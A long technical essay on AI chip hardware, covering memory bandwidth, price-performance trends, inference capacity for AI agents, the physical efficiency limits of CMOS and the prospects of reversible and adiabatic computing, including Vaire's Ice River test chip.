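Even so, a B200 reads data from memory much more slowly than it can do arithmetic. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate the next token for one user, the chip reads each weight it needs and uses it in one multiply-add. At 8 terabytes per second, it reads 16 trillion 4-bit weights each second. Without sparsity, it can do 5,000 trillion multiply-adds in that time, or about 300 for each weight it reads. Serving a single user therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

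Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But each user needs a separate store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text the model is processing. AI agents often work with very long texts, and their caches can fill the memory before there are enough users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how a chip that has run out of memory capacity in this way uses only a small part of both its computing speed and its memory bandwidth.

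SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that operators then have to move some of the caches to slower memory or to disks. Better HBM increases capacity and bandwidth but doesn't shorten every delay. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while the wait for a piece of data hasn't improved at all.

### Rack-scale networking

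Large models don't fit on one GPU, so operators split them across several. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet and gives each one 1.8 terabytes per second of network bandwidth. The switches between the GPUs can add up partial results as they pass through, which halves the traffic for some operations.

A trillion weights at 4 bits take up 500 gigabytes. Three B200 GPUs could barely hold them, and reading them all once would take about 21 milliseconds. If every token requires a full read, no user could get more than 48 tokens per second. Spreading the weights over 72 GPUs cuts the read to 0.9 milliseconds, plus communication time.

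A larger group of GPUs also leaves more room for caches on each one. If eight B200s share one copy of this model, each has about 130 gigabytes left over. If 72 share it, each has 185 gigabytes left over, over 40% more with the same memory chips.

This gain shrinks as the group grows, because the weights already take up under 4% of the memory in a 72-GPU cabinet. Distance is another limit, because electrical signals at 200 gigabits per second fade quickly in a cable. NVIDIA therefore has to pack the GPUs close together, which makes them harder to cool. Beyond the cabinet, data travels over slower networks.

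### Price-performance since 2023

Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance grows by 49% a year comes from sales and price data for 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Huawei, Amazon and Cambricon. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them:

> performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) ÷ Σ (price × units)

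This is an average that weights chips by how much buyers spend on them. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, fitted to 12 quarters, is 36–66% a year.

Before buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, growth was only 6% a year. By the end of 2025, two versions of Blackwell, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of the spending in the data. The GB200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 offered 2.33 times. So the 49% mostly reflects a single change of generation, and a study that ended in mid-2024 would have found almost no progress.

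A longer comparison supports the average, though. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

The study counts bit-operations, so an H100 gets the same score whether it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits or twice as many at 8 bits. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore gain a factor of 2 that the 49% doesn't include. Measured in bit-operations, the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, whereas Dally's chart, which counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, already puts the B200 at more than 900 times.

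Epoch's study uses peak speeds, so it also leaves out gains from software. According to Dally, six months of software work made the same H100 hardware 2.5 to 3 times as fast on MLPerf, a set of independent benchmarks. The hardware's peak speed, and so its score in the study, did not change.

### Capacity for running agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by how much inference (running a trained model) they can do, taking into account memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

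Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The Russian report gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. Blackwell chips provided 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of peak computing power, so they could run about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak computing power as the other chips. Larger memories and faster links probably explain much of this advantage, but support for 4-bit numbers also contributes.

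The index is a model, and a test with the language model Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted for the GB300. The rapid growth may not last. Li's model puts the GB300 at eight times the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but puts NVIDIA's VR200, the next step, at only about 2.2 times the GB300.

NVIDIA advertises a much larger gain for Vera Rubin, the VR200's generation, of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user receives 160 tokens per second. Such a ratio can become very large when the machines are compared at a speed the older one barely reaches. The same applies to a benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran only 1.4. A factor of 2.2 is safer for forecasting total capacity.

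### Shortages of packaging and memory

Because so much of the progress now depends on packaging and memory, their supply can limit how many AI chips reach buyers. In 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, attributed the shortage of AI chips to a lack of packaging capacity. A data centre can't use a logic die until it is packaged with its memory, and larger packages take up more packaging capacity per chip.

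Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a new process halved the cost of everything else, the total component cost would fall by only about a sixth.

The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI still expects a shortage soon, especially for agents with long contexts, because demand is growing faster.

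Smaller transistors would not relieve these shortages by themselves, and neither would superconducting or reversible logic circuits. Suppose a chip spends half its time reading memory and half calculating, with no overlap. Logic that is ten times as fast would make the whole chip only 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast logic would only double its speed.

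## The physical limits of conventional chips

Better designs reduce the number of signals that a calculation needs, and smaller transistors reduce the energy of each signal. But a conventional chip turns the energy of every signal into heat, and physics limits how small that energy can get. Published estimates of the remaining improvement range from a factor of 2 to about 3 million, largely because they describe different machines.

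### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum heat that a computer releases when it erases one bit. It follows from the definition of entropy:

1. A bit takes the form of a physical state, such as the charge on a wire. Suppose that W microscopic arrangements of the wire's particles count as a 0 and another W count as a 1. If both values are equally likely, the wire could be in any of 2W arrangements.
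2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves only W possible arrangements.
3. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. The wire's entropy therefore falls by k ln 2W − k ln W = k ln 2.
4. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy when they absorb an amount of heat equal to kT ln 2.

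At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this gives

> minimum heat = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At its peak efficiency, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ J for a 16-bit operation, 250 million times the minimum heat released by erasing one bit.

In *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, Frank (2022) explains why erasing a bit that a computer has calculated releases heat, even though the inputs fully determine that bit. If a circuit clears the bit without using the inputs, the correlation between them is lost irrecoverably in the random motion of the surroundings. The minimum heat then depends on how unpredictable the bit is without the inputs. With random inputs, the output of a NAND gate is 1 three times out of four, which amounts to 0.81 bits of information, so clearing it releases at least 0.81 × kT ln 2. Reversible circuits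 avoid this limit because they use the inputs to undo the calculation.

Michael Frank has studied reversible computing for over twenty years and now works for Vaire Computing, a company that develops it commercially. He made many of the published estimates for practical limits.

### Why reliable switches need about 100 kT

A transistor also has to keep its state while heat jostles its electrons. The chance that thermal motion carries an electron over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the switch is useless.

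An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz, so its transistors have about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances per second to fail. If every chance is independent, a barrier of 30 kT would result in 14 million errors per second, 50 kT in one every 35 seconds, and 70 kT in one in about 500 years. A data centre with 1.5 million of these chips would still have an error every three hours at 70 kT, but would have only one every eight years at 80 kT.

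Frank and Edwards (2023) make a related argument in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. To make the current r times larger when a transistor is on than when it is off, the gate has to change the energy of each electron in the channel by at least kT ln r. For a ratio of 100,000, that is 11.5 kT per electron. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022) estimates that the industry's roadmap implies a charge of about 14 electrons in each nanosheet by 2037, which gives a total of about 160 kT per nanosheet.

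Both calculations support the rule of thumb in an older talk, *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004), that a reliable bit needs roughly 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, about 140 times the Landauer limit. This minimum depends on temperature and on how many errors the user can tolerate, so smaller transistors don't lower it.

Chips have approached their energy limits more slowly than Frank expected. In 2004 he expected them to reach 100 kT within 8 to 15 years, and a nearer limit of about 5 attojoules, caused by leakage, in four to eight years. His talk with Edwards puts the minimum energy of a transistor gate in 2022 at about 5 attojoules. Transistors therefore took some 18 years to reach the nearer limit, and they were still about 12 times above 100 kT.

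### From a single switch to a working circuit

A signal in a real circuit has to do more than flip one minimum-sized transistor. Frank's *Scaling Path* talk starts from a minimum gate energy of about 2 electronvolts (eV), which is 77 kT, and lists what multiplies it:

- The fastest logic uses transistors 10 to 20 times the minimum width, because wider transistors deliver more current.
- Other parts of the transistor, such as its junctions, have capacitance too and roughly double the energy.
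- Each input of a logic gate usually drives two transistors, one NMOS and one PMOS.
- Each output feeds about three further logic gates, which engineers call a fan-out of three.
- The capacitance of the wires doubles the energy again.

These rounded factors multiply to between 240 and 480. Frank gets a total of 375 to 600 from the industry's 2015 roadmap. With a factor of about 500, a logic signal needs around 1,000 eV (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ J), or 56,000 times the Landauer limit.

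The result is accurate only to within about a factor of two. In another talk, Frank (2022) used the 2017 roadmap to put the practical limit at about 500 eV and called this a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate. Frank's 2023 talk with Edwards projects that typical signal energies will level off at about 1,250 eV around 2030.

The factor of 500 is also less fundamental than the 100 kT. Designers could use narrower transistors, for example, if buyers accepted slower chips. The fan-out would be harder to avoid, because most intermediate results in a calculation go to more than one place.

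### A model of an ideal CMOS chip

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit differently. They asked how efficient a CMOS chip could become if designers optimised everything for energy, and split the energy of one FLOP into two parts:

> energy per FLOP = transistor energy + wire energy
>
> transistor energy = Q × N
>
> wire energy = c × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP. The wire formula uses the same range for N, on the assumption that there is one charged wire per switch. In that formula, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. The formula is the CV² of an ordinary signal, with the capacitance written as c × L.

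| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier estimates, equal to 7–240 kT |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, without and with overhead |
| c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | lowest practical voltage, up to the roadmap's projection |

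The range for N is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. Its 16 AND gates and 12 adders need 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues rounded down to 300 to allow for better layouts. If 10% of them switch during an operation, N is 30. For the upper end, they added ten times as many transistors for control and assumed that all of them switch. A tenfold overhead is consistent with the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, there are still ten times as many as the 4,800 or so that a bare multiplier would need.

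The researchers estimated wire length from the H100's power and got about 240 nm per transistor, five times the spacing between gates at the 3 nm node. They assumed a 1-volt supply and attributed all of the power to wires. Assuming 0.7 volts and half of the power in wires gives almost the same length. The lower end of the range assumes that gates could eventually sit 2.5 nm apart, while the roadmap's projection for 2037 is 38 nm.

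The capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Replacing the insulation between wires with a perfect vacuum would reduce it by at most a factor of four, so the lower end of that range is very optimistic.

Since nobody knows the true limits of these quantities, Ho and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each one and calculating the efficiency. They drew the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so N was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. They also let the quantities vary together, by random amounts and in either direction, because a design that lowers one may raise another.

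The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4 bits. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times the energy, so the estimate for 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues concluded that progress had a 50% chance of stopping before that point.

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Improvements over the H100 therefore range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation, and from about 8-fold to 5,000-fold within two.

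The paper's wire calculation is inconsistent. The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, fits a formula with V instead of V². The correct range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The main result seems unaffected, because independent draws with V² give a geometric mean of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

### How realistic the ideal chip is

In the middle of the model's ranges, switching a transistor takes 0.17 attojoules, while Mamaluy and colleagues calculated 30–50 attojoules for a present-day transistor. If the gate kept its present capacitance of 64 attofarads, the supply voltage would have to fall to about 50 millivolts to reach 0.17 attojoules, but a transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current even tenfold. The gate's capacitance would therefore have to shrink a great deal as well.

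The wires would need similar changes. The middle values are 0.24 volts, a fifth of today's wire length and a third of today's capacitance per metre. Together they would make each wire about 130 times as efficient as in the H100, with the lower voltage alone contributing a factor of 8.

Two of the model's simplifications make the ceiling too high. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because they estimated that a chip with 80 billion modern fin-shaped transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts. But leakage is that low only at fairly high voltages. At 0.1 volts, the bottom of their range, a transistor's current can change by at most a factor of 46 between off and on, so leakage would matter a great deal. The lower end of the range for Q is also doubtful. At 7 kT, roughly one switching event in a thousand would fail, and correcting the errors would take extra circuits and energy.

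The model also covers only the arithmetic unit. By the paper's figures, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80. At the estimated ceiling, the same energy would power about 23,000 operations. A chip could get close to the ceiling only if it used each number thousands of times or if memory improved as much as arithmetic.

The model's definition of CMOS leaves out optical links, carbon nanotube wires and circuits that compute inside memory. If any of these becomes practical, chips could exceed the estimate even without reversible logic.

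### Remaining room for a current accelerator

The H100 dates from 2022. NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, performs 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits without sparsity, according to SemiAnalysis, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives a figure of 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. NVIDIA has reportedly raised the GPU's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*).

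| Precision | Rubin's peak efficiency | Estimated ceiling | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J | about 310 |
| 16 bits | 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J | about 170 |

The room left for efficiency gains depends on precision, because Rubin runs only about 9 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, compared with a factor of 16 in the model. NVIDIA has concentrated on low-precision formats. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about a quarter more efficient than the H100, so four years of progress have hardly brought 16-bit arithmetic closer to its limit.

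NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. The whole site's peak efficiency is then 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at 4 bits and 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, nearly as high as for the GPU alone. But if every GPU drew 2.3 kilowatts, only 0.2 kilowatts per GPU would be left for cooling, networking and other processors, so the GPUs probably can't all run at their full rating at once.

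### What the industry roadmap promises

Frank and Edwards (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Industry perspective*. They read the industry's public roadmaps as showing only about a twofold improvement in the energy efficiency of logic gates over the next dozen years, or 6% a year. They attribute this slow progress partly to the difficulty of printing smaller features, but ultimately to the minimum energy difference that a reliable transistor needs.

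Frank has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Silicon Semiconductor's *Reversible computing and near zero-energy silicon chips* (2025) introduces him as a senior scientist at Vaire Computing, and the article with Edwards presents reversible logic as the inevitable successor to conventional chips. But he had already reported the same factor of two in 2022, when he worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory.

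The 2022 edition of the roadmap also supports his arithmetic. According to the 2023 talk, a given chip area could do 14.6 times as much work in 2037 as in 2022 if all of its transistors ran at full speed, but it would produce about 8 times as much heat. To keep the heat constant, designers would have to reduce the clock frequency from 3.18 GHz to 440 MHz, and the chip would then do only twice as much work as in 2022.

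In *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024) draw a milder conclusion from the roadmap. They expect CMOS progress to slow but not stop soon, though they too consider rising power density one of the most serious problems. TSMC's plans also suggest faster improvement than a factor of two in twelve years. Its A14 node is supposed to use 25–30% less power than N2, and two such steps in six years would improve efficiency 1.8- to 2-fold. However, TSMC's figures include gains from better circuit layouts, so they may not be comparable to the roadmap's gate energies.

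The factor of two also depends on normal supply voltages. In preliminary simulations for the 2023 talk, Frank and Edwards lowered the voltage of conventional circuits to whatever level gave the most work per watt. At very low power levels, the circuits then did up to 25 times as much work within the same power limit. But an AI accelerator runs at much higher power, and circuits at such low voltages are too slow to be worth buying while chips cost far more than their electricity.

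The efficiency of the whole chip can also improve by more than the factor of two. The same talk compares two record-holding supercomputers, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, and the speakers attribute a factor of about 200 to better transistors and another factor of about 200 to better system design. Dally expects a further tenfold gain for AI chips from number formats, sparsity and data movement. If gates also improved twofold and the gains multiplied fully, AI chips would become about 20 times as efficient.

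### Reconciling 2, 10, 200 and 3 million

The factor of 10 also comes from the 2023 talk. Beyond the roadmap's factor of two, Frank and Edwards saw room for perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise disrupts the gates. Multiplying the two gives 8, which they rounded to 10.

The largest estimate comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The Landauer limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, 3 million times the roughly 10¹³ FLOP/J of present chips.

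An ordinary multiplier erases much more than 10 bits, because every logic gate overwrites its previous output. A simple 8-bit multiplier needs 64 AND gates and 56 adders, or about 320 gates in total if a full adder takes five. If each gate erases one bit, the factor would drop from 3 million to about 100,000. Transistors that discard all their signal energy can't get near even that figure, because a reliable signal needs around 100 kT.

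| Remaining gain | What the estimate describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 2 | logic gates on the industry's roadmap, at normal voltages | Frank and Edwards |
| about 10 | the same gates, improved until thermal noise disrupts them | Frank and Edwards |
| about 200 | an ideal CMOS chip, compared with an H100 at 16 bits | Ho and colleagues |
| about 3 million | any machine that erases only 10 bits per operation | Forethought |

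Only the figures of 10 and 200 really conflict, since both concern conventional transistors. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, switching one transistor and charging its wire takes about 2.2 eV. Frank puts the energy of a practical signal at about 1,000 eV, roughly 450 times as much. That ratio is almost exactly his overhead for wide transistors, fan-out and wires, most of which Ho and colleagues' model leaves out of the energy per switch.

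Frank's signal energy can also replace the energy per switch in the model. With the middle value for N, 300 switches per 4-bit operation, and 1,000 eV per switch, the ceiling would be 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, or 1.4 times Rubin's efficiency. But one of Frank's signals drives about six transistors, so 300 switches may need only 50 signals. The ceiling would then be 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 8 times Rubin's efficiency. Frank's assumptions therefore reduce the model's factor from several hundred to between 1 and 10.

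The roadmap's factor of two is the better guide for gates over the next decade, because it assumes transistors that manufacturers plan to make and voltages at which chips run fast. The factor of 200 is an upper bound that would require much lower voltages, much smaller capacitances and users who accept slow chips.

A US Department of Energy programme that Kaarsberg (2024) presented has an even more ambitious target. It aims to increase the energy efficiency of microelectronics 1,000-fold over two decades, or by 41% a year. If logic gates contribute only a factor of two, the remaining factor of 500 has to come from chip design, memory, software or new kinds of hardware.

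### What the ceiling permits

A limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computation can fall, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Ho and colleagues used, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ J, enough for about 10²² FLOP at their 16-bit ceiling. A $26,000 H100 running at peak speed for four years delivers about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its purchase price. Hardware would have to become some 2,000 times cheaper per FLOP before it cost as little as electricity at the ceiling.

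The ceiling also leaves room for much larger training runs. A one-gigawatt data centre running at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J for 100 days would perform 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If its chips were instead ten times as efficient as Rubin, it would perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues considered the most extreme case, a training run that uses as much energy in a year as the whole world did in 2021. They put the world's primary energy, which includes fuel for transport and heating as well as electricity, at about 5 × 10²⁰ J:

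> FLOP per year = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J × 5 × 10²⁰ J ≈ 10³⁵ FLOP

This is about 10 billion times the computation that trained GPT-4. Varying the efficiency estimate by one standard deviation puts the bound between 3 × 10³⁴ and 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues think that training runs beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably require a radical change in hardware, such as adiabatic computing.

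## Reversible computing

A reversible computer would return most of its signal energy to the power supply for reuse, instead of turning it all into heat. This requires logic that doesn't discard information and circuits that charge and discharge slowly. Engineers can build both from ordinary CMOS transistors, but the circuits are slower and larger than conventional ones, so whether they are worth building depends as much on chip prices as on physics.

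### Gates with and without information loss

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, and each output pattern must come from exactly one input pattern, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains.

The Toffoli gate meets this condition. It has three inputs, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged, and it flips c if a and b are both 1. When c starts at 0, the third output is the same as that of an AND gate:

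| Inputs a, b | AND gate | Toffoli gate with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

No two rows of the last column are the same, so the inputs are always recoverable. Applying the gate a second time sets c back to 0.

In his *Scaling Path* talk, Frank points out that a circuit only has to be reversible for the states that actually occur. If the designer guarantees that c is 0 beforehand, the circuit doesn't have to handle c = 1. It can raise c to 1 when a and b are both 1, and later lower it back to 0 under the same condition. This makes reversible logic much easier to build from transistors.

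### Bennett's method

A long calculation produces many intermediate results, and a reversible computer can't just erase them. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer considered keeping a record of every operation but gave up on the idea because the records would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to get rid of them:

1. Run the calculation forwards and keep the intermediate results.
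2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This is reversible, because the computer can clear the copy again by comparing it with the original.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate result to its blank starting state.

Only the input and the answer remain. The calculation takes about twice as many steps as before and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results while it runs.

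Bennett later reduced the memory needed by recomputing some results instead of storing them. The computer runs the first half of the calculation and keeps only the resulting state, called a checkpoint. It then runs the second half from the checkpoint and repeats the first half to clear it. The computer applies the same method to each half, and to each half of those, so doubling the length of the calculation triples the number of steps but adds only one checkpoint.

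Dividing the calculation into more than two segments saves time at the cost of memory. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, give the general formula. With k segments at each of h levels, a calculation of kʰ steps takes (2k − 1)ʰ reversible steps and h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For a calculation that conventionally takes 1,024 steps:

| Segments per level | Levels | Reversible steps | Checkpoints |
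|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 11 |

Going from the top row to the second cuts the memory 16-fold and less than doubles the number of steps. The bottom row takes 58 times as many steps as the conventional calculation, so it would probably waste more energy than it saved. These numbers assume that each step depends on the complete state before it. Calculations with independent parts can do better.

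A computer can also erase a checkpoint now and then. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that the best plan for a long calculation is to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one checkpoint, and repeat. If an erasure takes eight times as much energy as a reversible step and memory holds four checkpoints, the best block advances the calculation by four steps, using nine reversible steps and one erasure. The block uses as much energy as 17 reversible steps, or 4.25 for each step of progress, compared with 9 if the computer erases a checkpoint after every step.

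If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible step, the computer should always erase. Even when an erasure takes five times the energy of a reversible step, a computation with eight checkpoints can use more energy under the plan with the fewest erasures than under the plan that erases every checkpoint. Running more slowly reduces the energy of a reversible step relative to an erasure, so longer blocks become worthwhile. The analysis leaves out the energy for the clock, wiring and storage, which matters on a real chip.

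### Adiabatic switching

A conventional circuit wastes ½CV² of energy each time it charges a capacitance C, because it applies the full supply voltage V at once. This waste doesn't depend on the transistors' resistance, so transistors that conduct better don't reduce it.

Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so the circuit's voltage never lags far behind. If the ramp takes a time t, the charge CV flows as a steady current of CV/t. A current I heats a resistance R at a rate of I²R, so over the whole ramp

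> loss = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. A ramp lasting 20 RC wastes a twentieth of CV², which is a tenth of the conventional loss. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss. When the supply voltage ramps back down, the charge flows back to the supply, which recovers most of the energy.

The charge can return only if the right transistors are conducting, and which ones conduct depends on the values of other signals. If the circuit has already overwritten the inputs of a gate, the path back no longer exists, and the gate has to dump its charge. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates about CV² rather than kT ln 2. For a switch in a 45 nm process, he calculates that CV² is 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ J, about 720,000 times the Landauer limit.

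Reversible logic today saves the ordinary switching energy of a circuit. This answers the common objection that it is pointless while chips are still so far above the Landauer limit.

### Recovering the energy with a resonator

An ordinary power supply delivers energy but can't take it back. Adiabatic circuits instead use a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between a coil's magnetic field and the charge on the circuit's capacitance. The resonator's voltage acts as both the power supply and the clock. A driver adds a little energy each cycle to replace what the system loses.

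The simplest resonator produces a sine wave, but adiabatic logic works better with a trapezoidal wave, which ramps up, stays flat, ramps down and stays flat again. During the flat stretches, one stage of the circuit can hold its values while the next stage switches. Frank's design combines several coil-and-capacitor circuits that oscillate at odd multiples of the basic frequency, and their outputs add up to nearly a trapezoidal wave.

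A resonator's quality factor is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. Frank wanted a factor of at least 1,000 and got about 3,000 in a simulation of a freely swinging resonator, which is a loss of 0.2% per cycle. When the resonator drives a circuit, his target was to lose no more than 10% of the energy stored in the circuit's capacitance, and in 2022 he had yet to confirm that the design could meet this target. A 10% loss would make the system about ten times as efficient as one that discards all of its signal energy, a much smaller gain than the quality factor alone might suggest.

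### How leakage limits slow operation

According to the adiabatic formula, an ever slower circuit would lose ever less energy. But transistors leak all the time, so a longer cycle also wastes more energy through leakage. Thornton gives the loss per cycle as approximately

> loss = A/t + fixed loss + P × t

where A is RC × CV² and P is the leakage power. Some circuit families have a fixed loss that no amount of slowing removes. In two of the eight that Thornton compares, it amounts to about a tenth of CV².

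Without a fixed loss, the best ramp time is √(A/P), and the minimum energy loss is 2√(AP). Cutting leakage 100-fold therefore reduces the minimum loss only tenfold, and the circuit has to run ten times slower to reach it.

Thornton's 45 nm switch has a capacitance of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads and runs at 1.1 volts. If its resistance is 10,000 ohms and it leaks one nanoamp, the best ramp takes 5.6 nanoseconds and wastes about 80 times less energy than conventional switching. If it leaks 100 nanoamps, the best ramp takes 0.56 nanoseconds, and the saving shrinks to a factor of eight. Fast transistors with low threshold voltages, which conventional designers prefer, are poorly suited to this kind of logic.

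Frank suggests thicker gate insulators and very low temperatures to reduce leakage. He and his colleagues at Sandia simulated adiabatic circuits in old 350 nm and 180 nm processes. To minimize energy loss, he initially chose a target frequency of 230 kHz for the resonator, about 8,000 times slower than an H100's clock. Thornton warns that an energy figure means little unless the circuit's speed is also given, because a slower clock can make almost any adiabatic circuit look efficient.

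### Vaire's Ice River chip

Vaire Computing, the London company where Frank now works, wants to build reversible chips for AI. By May 2025 it had about 20 employees and had raised $10 million in total (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*).

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines a resonator with two simple kinds of logic circuit: adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a chain. Clarke writes in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the chip uses a 22 nm process with planar transistors. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told him that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately left the logic unoptimised.

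Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor as the energy of the logic signals divided by the energy lost per cycle. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1, because it loses everything. The share of energy that a circuit recovers is one minus the inverse of the factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report by the trade publication EE Times, gives these results for a data frequency of 500 MHz:

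| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, which agrees with the adder's result. It dates the test to August. Quantum Zeitgeist dates Vaire's announcement to 9 March 2025, probably by mistake, since Kahn reported in May that nobody had tested the chip yet. The 50% figure in that month's headlines came from a simulation.

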